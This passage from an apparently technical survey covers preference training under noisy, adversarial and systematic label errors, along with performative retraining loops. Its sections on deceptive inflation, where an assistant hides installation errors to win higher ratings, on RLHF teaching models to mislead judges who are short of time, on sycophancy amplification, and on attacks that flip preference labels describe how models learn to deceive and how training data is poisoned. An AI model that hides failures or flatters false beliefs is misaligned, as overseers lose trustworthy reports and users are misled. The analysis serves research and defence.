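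The limit on the parameters' size is important because it also limits the model's score gap in favour of the recorded choice. Rearranging the formula shows that the corrected loss is the ordinary loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times this gap. With ε = 0.2, the correction subtracts one third of the gap for each label. Preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, and for such a pair taken alone, the corrected loss falls without bound as the gap grows. Ordinary DPO also increases the gap, but its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

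### Knowing the flip rate

The theorem assumes that ε is known, and a wrong value can distort the estimated gap. Suppose the true rate is 0.2 and 68% of the labels favour A. Assuming a rate of 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 0.97, which is still too small but better than no correction. Assuming 0.3 gives 2.94, more than twice the true gap. At 0.35, the estimated probability for A would be 1.1, so the loss has no minimum and the gap grows until something other than the loss stops it. If the rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low.

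Labels on one pair aren't enough to determine the flip rate, because a 68% share also fits a true preference of 68% with no flips. Comparisons among three answers could help in principle. If the recorded labels favour A over B 68% of the time and B over C 68% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a recorded share for A over C of 82% with no flips and 76% with a flip rate of 20%. This test assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, so any real departure from it could be mistaken for labelling errors.

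In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by trying several values. They first tested the method on labels they had flipped themselves, training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the true scores. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the corrected method reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the correction raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94, still below the 0.99 reached with clean labels.

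The advantage was smaller on real conversations, where nobody knows the flip rate. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, setting ε to 0.1 worked best. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the win rate improved by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. An ε of 0.1 is well below other estimates of the noise in this dataset, so the best setting for training may be a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

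### Guarantees for short training runs

The results so far describe the minimum of a loss, but developers usually stop fine-tuning long before reaching it. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) instead analyse a limited number of training steps, using ordinary losses such as DPO's without correcting for noise. They study how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. Ranking a pair correctly is easier than recovering the true gap, since flipping labels at a constant rate leaves the order intact.

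In this setting, each prompt has one of two correct answers, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters around different directions. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the bound on the ranking error is close to zero and stays the same for every flip rate ε up to a limit. With N labels, that limit is below 50% by an amount proportional to √(log N / N), so going from 200 labels to 20,000 shrinks the gap about sevenfold. For looser clusters, the number of labels required grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. The same 1/(1 − 2ε)² factor appears in the corrected loss.

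Im and Li then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on statements about an AI's attitudes, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels and averaging ten runs at each rate. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the topic whose two clusters were further apart. An instruction-tuned version of the model, which separated the clusters more widely, was also more robust, while a smaller model was less robust. These results help explain why training on noisy labels works as well as it does when the distinctions are clear. They are less reassuring about subtle distinctions, and even when the model's ranking is right, the strength of its preference can be wrong.

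### Finding the wrong labels

One can also try to identify and remove the flipped labels instead of correcting the average. The obvious candidates are labels to which the trained model gives a low probability. Liang and colleagues show why ordinary DPO makes flipped labels hard to spot. If the true preference is 60% and 30% of the labels flip, the best fit to the noisy data gives a correct label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. An error of four percentage points on each is enough to erase the difference, and a model may easily be that far off during training. DPO also gives the most weight to the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability, and these include many of the flipped ones.

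ROPO reduces the weight of labels that strongly contradict the model and alternates between training and dropping a fixed share of pairs with the highest loss. The objective never increases and can't fall below zero, so its value converges, but the procedure could still drop the wrong labels. In tests with two models of about 7 billion parameters, flipping an extra 40% of labels reduced the win rate by at most 4%.

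Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further with Hölder-DPO. They require that a flipped label's influence fall to zero as the model becomes certain the label is wrong, and prove that DPO, conservative DPO and the corrected loss all lack this property. Their method multiplies each label's weight in the training update by the model's probability for that label, raised to a power γ, usually 2. A label with a probability of 1% keeps almost its full weight under DPO, but only about a ten-thousandth of it under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2.

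The method also estimates the share of flipped labels without any clean data. For HH-RLHF, the estimate was about 25%. Removing the suspect labels improved the win rate of every training method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data.

There are two reasons to read the 25% estimate cautiously. First, it depends on γ. In a film-review test where the true flip rate was 40%, the usual γ of 2 gave an estimate of 24%, and values from 1 to 8 gave estimates from 24% to 44%. The estimates were nearly perfect, however, on a cleaner version of the HH-RLHF conversations with artificial flips. Second, Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the suspect labels came from harmful requests where both answers gave the user information instead of refusing. An annotator forced to pick between two bad answers may be choosing arbitrarily rather than making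 a mistake.

The proof assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. This is reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but not when the true preference is 60–40, because a flipped label then has a probability of 40%. Any filter of this kind can also remove labels that reflect minority tastes rather than errors. If 80% of people prefer A and nobody makes mistakes, dropping the least probable 20% of labels leaves only labels that favour A.

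### Hostile flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (October 2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who can choose which labels to flip, up to K of N. They look for a guarantee that covers every possible choice of K labels, because errors chosen by an attacker don't average out.

In a log-linear policy, reversing a label changes the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, by a fixed amount equal to β times the difference between the two answers' features. Developers can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do. The Trim-K defence removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, without trying to guess which labels the attacker reversed.

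After trimming, the gradient differs from the clean one by at most Δ. Part of Δ comes from the good data that trimming discards. The rest is at most K/(N − K) times the largest effect among the pairs that remain. Each training step of size η adds an error of at most ηΔ. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, each step also multiplies the existing difference by at most 1 − ημ. The errors then form a geometric series, so the attacked run stays within Δ/μ of the clean one, however long it lasts. Without that curvature, the difference can grow with every step.

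The result is therefore guaranteed only to be near the clean solution, and more data doesn't help if the attacker controls the same share of it. The guarantee also requires K to be at least the true number of flipped labels and training to stay in a bounded region.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and reversed 30% of the labels. They describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean labels, so lower is better.

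| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Corrected loss, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with a penalty on parameter changes | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The corrected loss is the best of the four against random flips and by far the worst against targeted ones. It divides by 1 − 2ε, which multiplies the effect of flipping any label by 2.5 when ε is 0.3. The term it subtracts cancels this extra effect on average when flips are random, but an attacker's flips all push training in a chosen direction, and the correction amplifies them.

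Trim-K works well when the attacker flips the same pairs that Trim-K removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, and trimming caught only 42% of them while discarding good data. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters helped against this attack, but the penalty does harm when few labels are wrong. In smaller tests with only 5% of the labels reversed, the penalised methods ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did.

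### When the flip rate depends on the prompt

Ordinary labelling mistakes probably fall between the extremes of careless annotators and attackers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the content and on how the two responses compare. Allowing for this variation doesn't always make much difference. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the constant-rate correction had a relative error 0.026 higher than the new method's when flips were random, and 0.030 higher when they depended on the features. Ordinary DPO did worse in both cases, by 0.25 and 0.14. However, the researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which real projects may not have.

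Im and Li remark that if each label has its own flip rate, their theorem should apply with the average rate. This is reasonable when high flip rates are scattered among the prompts, but it can fail badly when they are concentrated on one kind of prompt.

Suppose that, on every prompt, people who made no mistakes would choose answer A 80% of the time. Annotators flip 10% of the labels on nine tenths of the prompts. On the remaining tenth, perhaps questions where a wrong answer sounds more expert, they flip 70%. The average flip rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 70% = 16%, which seems low. Over the whole dataset, 70.4% of labels favour A, the same share as if the flip rate were 16% on every prompt.

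On the ordinary prompts, 74% of the labels favour A. On the difficult prompts, the share is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 38%, so most labels favour B. Correcting with the average error rate of 16% makes this worse, because it moves every share away from one half. The estimate for the ordinary prompts rises to 85%, somewhat above the true 80%, while the estimate for the difficult prompts falls from 38% to 32%. With β at 0.5 and an even reference policy, training would then converge to a policy that gives the better answer on the difficult prompts 19% of the time, compared with 94% under clean labels.

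## Systematic errors that more feedback cannot remove

On the difficult prompts just described, 38% of labels favour answer A. People who made no mistakes would choose A 80% of the time, but annotators reverse 70% of those choices. The labels would also favour A 38% of the time if people who made no mistakes chose A only 20% of the time and annotators reversed 30% of those choices, because both cases give 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. A is the better answer in the first case and B in the second, so the labels alone cannot show which answer is better.

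Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it produce the same distribution of data. More labels would give a more precise estimate of the 38% but wouldn't show which answer is better. Flipping labels at a constant rate below one half doesn't cause this problem, because the better answer is still chosen more often.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The two cases are world 1, where A is better on difficult prompts, and world 2, where B is. They are otherwise identical. Difficult prompts make up a share α of all prompts, and giving the worse answer to one of them incurs a loss of Δ, so always doing so produces an average loss of γ = αΔ per prompt. A learner is any procedure that collects n labels and then outputs a policy. It may use randomness and may choose later questions based on earlier labels, as a feedback loop does when it samples answers from its current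 policy.

1. The learner's first question cannot depend on which world it is in, because it has no labels yet.
2. For any given question, each label has the same probability in both worlds. The first question and its label therefore have the same joint distribution in both.
3. If the first t questions and labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so does the next question, which the learner computes from them, and so does its label. By induction, the same holds for the whole record of n labels.
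4. The learner computes its policy from that record. Let q be the average probability that this policy gives answer A on a difficult prompt. Then q is the same number in both worlds.
5. The expected loss is γ(1 − q) in world 1 and γq in world 2. These add up to γ, so at least one of them is γ/2 or more.

The result holds for any number of labels. A learner that chooses by coin toss on difficult prompts loses γ/2 in both worlds, and no learner has a lower worst-case loss.

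A training loop that treats its labels as correct does worse than the coin in world 1. With β at 0.5 and an even reference policy, it converges to a 27% probability of answer A, whereas clean labels would lead to 94% in world 1 and 6% in world 2. The loop can reach the exact optimum of its objective, with no remaining noise, and still favour the wrong answer.

### An exponential bound and a missing bit

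Gaikwad's *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* sets out to prove a limit of this kind, but the bound it reaches has a different shape. The paper also has two worlds, + and −, whose rewards differ only on a share α of hard prompts. On those prompts, a label favours the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in world + and ½ − ε in world −. On all other prompts, labels are even coin tosses. If γ is the value lost by following the other world's best policy, the theorem states that after n labels every learner has an expected loss, in at least one of the worlds, of at least

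$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon)$$

The proof bounds the total evidence that the labels provide for telling the worlds apart. Each label on a hard prompt provides evidence κ, the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability ½ + ε and one that does so with probability ½ − ε. On average, at most nα of the labels fall on hard prompts, so the total evidence is at most nακ. A standard inequality then implies that a learner guesses the wrong world with probability at least ¼e^(−nακ).

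If α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, then κ = 0.2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.081. The bound becomes (γ/4)(2/3)^(n/100), which falls by a third with every hundred additional labels.

| Labels | Gaikwad's lower bound | Lower bound from identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25γ | 0.5γ |
| 100 | 0.17γ | 0.5γ |
| 500 | 0.033γ | 0.5γ |
| 1,000 | 0.0043γ | 0.5γ |
| 2,000 | 0.00008γ | 0.5γ |

This lower bound falls so fast that it allows a learner to nearly solve the problem after a thousand labels, which is a small dataset for preference training. It is therefore hardly an impossibility result, and the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins", claims much more than the bound proves.

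But the definitions do not support the exponential decline. Suppose that in world +, action 1 is truly better on some hard prompt and labels favour it with probability 0.6. World − reverses the rewards on hard prompts, so action 0 is truly better, and labels favour it with probability 0.4. Labels therefore favour action 1 with probability 0.6 in both worlds. κ counts a bit recording whether the label favours the truly better action. The probability of that event differs between the worlds, but a learner could observe the event only if it already knew which action was better.

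When the evidence is correctly set to zero, the two-world proof applies, so the loss is at least γ/2 for every n. Gaikwad's inequality still holds because γ/2 is larger than its stated lower bound, but more labels would not help, since they cannot distinguish the two worlds (non-identifiability).

The correction matters more for the proposed remedy. Gaikwad assumes an oracle that flags hard prompts and proves that a majority vote on flagged prompts identifies the world, with a number of queries of at most

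$$\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{\gamma}{\eta}$$

where η is the loss one will tolerate. With the values above, reducing the loss to a hundredth of γ takes about 4,600 prompts, of which about 230 carry a flag. But the majority on those 230 favours the same actions in both worlds, so the vote gives the same verdict in both and is wrong in one of them. The flag tells the learner that the labels may mislead, without telling it in which direction.

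Letting labels favour action 1 with probability 0.6 in world + and 0.4 in world − would repair the theorem, but it would also remove the systematic error. The distribution of labels would then differ between the two worlds, so the exponential would be right. But the labels would favour the better action in both worlds, which makes them ordinary noisy labels.

### Judges short of time

People who judge quickly rely on shortcuts, which tend to push their mistakes in the same direction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, after seeing a model's answer and argument. Judges without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. Training with a reward model built for this task raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41%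 to 65%. If that share is similar across questions, a majority vote among enough judges would reject a wrong answer before training but approve it afterward, and adding more judges would make that approval more certain.

The size of that effect is in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it left the passage out of the reward model's input entirely. When they fixed these bugs and re-ran one setting, which used a general reward model, with a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or test the setting behind the 65% figure, and they accept that training on human feedback creates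 an incentive to mislead. The bugs also illustrate non-identifiability. Without the passage, a reward model can learn from the question, answers and argument how convincing an argument sounds, but it cannot learn which answer is correct, however many labels it is trained on.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how changes in a rater's state during annotation might also distort labels, and how that distortion might pass into the reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency was evidently systematic, though the comparison doesn't show which verdicts are correct.

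### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gave the first formal treatment of judges who cannot see everything the system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and a person judges the assistant's work from the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, and a failed installation then leaves a blank log, as if the assistant had never tried.

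Suppose success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts fail. A person who sees a blank log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance of no attempt, so they value a blank log at −1.5 on average.

| Behaviour | Value as judged | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Install with normal logging | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 2.25 | 0 |
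| Do not install | −1.5 | 0 |

Training on these judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors, which scores best as long as the judge assigns a probability below two thirds to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a policy scores higher by making the judge overestimate it more. A judge who is too suspicious causes a different failure, overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally produces no output and the judge suspects that no output means no attempt, the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants.

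They prove that a policy that is best in the judge's eyes but not in truth must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in truth but not in the judge's eyes. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and that the judge chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule according to expected value given the judge's beliefs. The result holds even with unlimited comparisons, and the argument extends to DPO.

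Modeling the judge's beliefs and correcting for them works in some cases, but even when developers know those beliefs exactly, different reward functions can still predict the same feedback. For example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. Suppose that success is worth 6 either way and that a judge who sees this log thinks there is a 10% chance that suppression was on. A reward function that values success at 15 with suppression and 5 without gives the same average, 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6. It therefore predicts exactly the same choices by the judge, but it makes suppressing errors the best policy.

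Under the general theorem, two sets of values produce the same choices exactly when their difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. If only a zero difference meets this condition, the comparisons identify the true values, and small errors in modelling the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. In four toy tests, ordinary RLHF always missed the true optimum, while a version given the judge's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, since their theory left the values ambiguous in that test.

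Real beliefs are much harder to write down than these. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to make this more manageable by modelling the judge's beliefs about relevant features of the behaviour.

### Judges who reward agreement

Judges who have plenty of time and can see everything relevant can still prefer answers that say the user is right. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts that contain a false belief and compare answers that endorse it with answers that correct it. They measure bias as the average log-odds, over such pairs, that judges prefer the endorsing answer. They prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges' preferences, a reward model fitted to unlimited data scores endorsing answers higher on average exactly when this bias is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the reward model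 still scores endorsing answers higher on average when the bias is large enough relative to the error of the fit.

Counting wins can misidentify which answer the reward model favours on average. Suppose judges prefer the endorsing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time on nine tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the endorsement is absurd in those cases. The endorsing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so the reward model favours the correcting answer on average.

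Training then amplifies any bias in the reward. If every comparison favours endorsement 60–40, the score gap is 0.41. With β at 0.5, a model that endorsed the false belief half the time before training endorses it 69% of the time afterwards. The same bias has little effect on a model that strongly favoured the facts before training. If that model endorsed the false belief 1% of the time, the rate rises only to 2.2%.

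To measure how common this bias is, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a mistake, generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each prompt, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is consistent with this mechanism. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person's misconception then shapes both.

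### Training against the worst judge

One approach is to allow for a range of possible labelling errors instead of assuming that the labels are right. Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, let the judge's preference probability on every pair differ from the true one by up to ρ, and minimise the loss under the worst such judge.

For a given pair, the expected loss is p times the loss if A wins plus 1 − p times the loss if B wins. This is linear in p, so the worst p lies at one end of the allowed range, and moving there adds ρ times the difference between the two losses. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this difference is the size of the policy's implied score gap. The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus ρ times the average size of the gap. This penalty shrinks gaps in either direction and pulls the policy towards its reference,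 unlike the correction for random flips, which rewards larger gaps in favour of the recorded choice.

For a single pair with plenty of labels, the method moves the fitted preference towards an even split by ρ, but never past it. With ρ = 0.1, a recorded 80% becomes 70%, and the 38% on the difficult prompts becomes 48%. With ρ at 0.12 or more, the policy is indifferent between the two answers on those prompts, as in the coin toss of the two-world proof. The method thus limits the damage from a systematic error but does not identify the better answer.

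The theory's premises limit this protection. Li and colleagues require every true preference to lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the error bound ρ to be smaller than δ. If the true preference for A is 80%, δ is at most 0.2, so the error must be less than 20 percentage points. The theory therefore covers only recorded shares above 60%, which excludes the recorded share of 38%. More generally, an allowed error can reverse a preference only if the true preference is weaker than 75%.

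The algorithm also needs gradients that are correct on average for the loss under the true judge. This assumes access to the true judge, but the labels come from a different one. For log-linear policies with bounded parameters, the convergence theorem guarantees only that a randomly chosen iterate lies close to a nearly stationary point, where the objective has almost no slope but may not be at its minimum.

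### Bounds that degrade with misspecification

Another line of work asks how much performance suffers when no available reward model can represent the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds. In the notation used so far, with high probability it is at most of the order of

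$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[d\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta} + T\zeta^2\right]$$

N is the number of candidate reward functions, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and δ here is the chance that the bound fails. The misspecification ζ is the best candidate's largest error on any prompt and answer. When ζ is zero, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero in the standard cases where d grows slowly. When ζ is above zero, a shortfall of the order of ζ²/β per round can remain forever, and halving ζ cuts it to a quarter.

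This result shows graceful degradation, but for a flaw in the learner rather than the judge. Hong and colleagues assume numerical rewards whose noise averages to zero, so the feedback is right on average. If a judge's ratings are biased, the biased average takes the place of the true reward in the theorem, which then bounds the distance from the wrong optimum. The main version of the algorithm also requires ζ to be known in advance, and the paper leaves preference comparisons to future work.

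A similar calculation does work for biased judges, but its guarantee is weak when β is small. If the judge's scores are never off by more than b, then the policy that is optimal for those scores falls short of the true optimum by at most b²/(2β). With β = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the bound is 0.01. With the same b and a β of 0.001, as in Bai and colleagues' training run, the bound is 5, which guarantees almost nothing on a scale where a gap of 3 already means a 95% preference. The value of b also cannot be determined from the labels, because different values of b can produce the same labels.

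### Information that would break the tie

In the two-world proof, the labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner needs an observation whose distribution differs to tell the worlds apart. The most direct source is a better judge of the same inputs, such as an expert without a time limit or a person who sees the full record of what the system did. If trusted judges favour the better answer 80% of the time, a majority vote over 26 of their labels identifies the better answer to a given kind of difficult prompt with at least 99% probability, which a million of the original labels could not do.

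Gaikwad's flag can reduce the number of prompts that trusted judges must label. If 5% of prompts are difficult and nobody knows which, the judges must label about 520 random prompts to cover 26 difficult ones. With a reliable flag, they need to label only those 26. Gaikwad's practical suggestions include a held-out audit set and adjudicated comparisons. The comparisons supply the direction that the flag lacks. Another suggestion, to flag prompts on which two preference models disagree, is weaker because two models trained on the same biased labels may well make the same mistake.

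*ABC-Align* (2026) includes a synthetic test with two kinds of feedback. A teacher model judges by the true reward plus a bias in one fixed direction, while a separate set of labels follows the true reward with random noise. More feedback averages out the noise but not the bias, so the bias can be detected only by using the noisy labels.

Knowing the direction of an error can reduce the number of trusted labels needed. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the trained policy that stops it from endorsing false beliefs more often than the starting model did. The change is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse those beliefs. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement and knowledge of which of the users' beliefs are false. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, the policy could learn to use them to avoid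 the penalty.

Outcomes can also show whether a response was good. Unit tests can expose a faulty program that looked right, and a user who follows the hot-wash advice will eventually see the jumper shrink. Such evidence is often incomplete or slow to arrive. Lang and colleagues suggest letting judges question the system about what they could not see, but getting a model to reliably report the information it has is an unsolved problem.

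Developers can instead assume that the same qualities make answers better on both ordinary and difficult prompts. This assumption selects one of the two worlds, but developers cannot use the labels to check that choice. Relying on trusted labels also requires an assumption, namely that the experts do not share the users' misconception. If they do share it, their labels may also have the same distribution in both worlds, in which case the proof applies to those labels too.

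## Retraining on data the model has shaped

In the two-world proof, a learner could choose its questions but could not affect how people would answer them. A deployed model can influence people's answers. People who use a chat model every day get used to the tone and length of its answers, and they judge later answers by that standard. The data then depend on the model, so changing the model also changes the target of retraining.

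Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the standard theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, for example, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data z that people produce while that model is in use. Retraining fits the next model to the data from the current one:

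$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

### A target that follows the model

Suppose θ is the length of a chat model's answers, in hundreds of words. People who have never used the model want a length of 1. Once they are used to answers of length θ, they ask for 1 + 0.5θ. In each round, developers survey the users and train the model to match the average request. Starting from 0, the length goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. At 2, users ask for exactly the length they get, so the measured error is zero, although the answers are twice as long as people wanted before they used the model.

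This loop settles at zero error, which is the optimum of its own objective. Whether 2 is what people want depends on whether we count their original preference or their adapted one. Users may have learned to appreciate longer answers, or they may only have stopped expecting short ones, and the final survey would give the same result in both cases.

With a sensitivity of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the lengths in hundreds of words are 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and after 20 rounds the model writes nearly 19,000 words per answer. A stable point still exists at −5, but that is not a possible length, and retraining moves away from it. If developers capped answers at 2,000 words, the length would rise to the cap and stay there. The cap would be stable by definition, even though users would be asking for 2,500 words.

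### Why weak influence leads to a stable point

Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem uses three constants:

- Strong convexity γ: for any fixed data, the slope of the loss rises by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move.
- Smoothness β_s: the slope changes by at most β_s for each unit that the data move. The subscript separates this constant from the β of the KL penalty.
- Sensitivity L: moving the parameters by one unit moves the data distribution by at most L. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

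Now take two models a distance apart, deploy each, and retrain each on its own data.

1. By sensitivity, the two data distributions differ by at most L times the distance between the models.
2. By smoothness, the average slope at any given parameters differs between the two distributions by at most Lβ_s times that distance.
3. The first retrained model minimises the loss on the first distribution, so its slope there is zero. On the second distribution, its slope is therefore at most Lβ_s times the original distance.
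4. The second retrained model has zero slope on the second distribution. By strong convexity, the slope at the first retrained model is at least γ times the distance between the two retrained models.
5. Combining the last two steps, the retrained models are at most ρ times as far apart as the original ones, where

$$\rho = \frac{L\beta_s}{\gamma}$$

If ρ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting point. For squared error, β_s and γ are equal and ρ is just L, which is why retraining settled when L was 0.5 but not when it was 1.2. Shrinking the distance to the fixed point a thousandfold takes 10 rounds when ρ is 0.5 and almost 700 when ρ is 0.99.

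This argument assumes that developers see the whole distribution. With a finite survey, the loop has a noise floor again. If each round's average request has a standard error of 0.1, a loop with a sensitivity of 0.5 keeps varying around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.115, because half of each round's error carries over to the next. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.23. The model's influence on its users therefore amplifies sampling noise even when the loop is stable.

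Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three premises fails. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss linear in θ, where retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small the sensitivity. This matters for preference training because the Bradley–Terry loss flattens at large score gaps, so it is not strongly convex without a penalty. A neural network's loss is not even convex in its weights. For a language model, the theorem describes a mechanism, but nobody can measure ρ in a real training run.

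The sensitivity premise fails when people act on a threshold. Suppose the outcome is 1 when θ is at most one half and 0 when θ is higher. A model with θ = 0 produces the outcome 1, so retraining moves θ to 1. That produces the outcome 0, so retraining moves θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Thresholds are common. For example, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the students' actual chances jump at that cutoff.

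### A stable model need not be the best one

A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Retraining does not optimize for this, because each round minimizes loss on the current data without accounting for how the new model will change that data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which can be read as a choice between two products. Suppose a certain type of user would pick the first product 70% of the time without any influence. The model predicts a probability of ½ + θ and shows it as a recommendation, which raises the actual probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ.

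| Model | Predicted probability | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is wrong about its users, and retraining would move it back towards the stable model. It still has a lower error than the stable model because its exaggerated recommendations make people's choices more predictable. "Optimal" here refers only to the loss function, so a developer who cared about the users might well prefer the stable model.

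When the model's influence on the data is weak, it hardly matters whether training finds a stable model or an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2LL_z/γ of each other, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When influence is strong, a stable model can be the worst available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that predictions can match actual frequencies in every group and still have the highest possible performative loss. In an extreme case, an event happens with exactly the probability the model predicts. A forecast of 50% is then perfectly calibrated and stable but has a squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would come true and have no error.

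### Above the threshold

Simple retraining can fail once ρ reaches 1, and more sophisticated algorithms are unlikely to find a stable model efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete as soon as ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the accuracy required. PPAD-complete problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. The hardness result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

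The difficulty concerns the worst case and arises with many parameters and limits on their values. Strong influence alone does not cause it, since the stable length of −5 took one line of algebra to find. Developers can also add a penalty that raises γ until ρ falls below 1, though Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful equilibria.

Another option is to replace the single model with a mixture, from which the developer picks a model at random each time, as in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the pooled data that the mixture produced. In the threshold example, an even mixture of models at 0.5 and 0.501 is very close to stable. The first produces the outcome 1 and the second the outcome 0, so the average squared error is 0.2505, and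 the best single model would have scored 0.25 on the same data. Both models are still wrong by about one half every time, so a mixture can be very close to stable without predicting well.

Many ordinary learning algorithms produce such mixtures without being designed to. On a convex loss, the average regret of online gradient descent against the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks to zero. Low average regret is nearly the definition of a stable mixture, and Farina and Perdomo prove that the smaller it is, the more stable an even mixture of all the models so far will be, however people respond to each model. But like the guarantee for averaged scores, this one does not cover the latest model, so a developer who wanted it would have to keep serving old versions at random.

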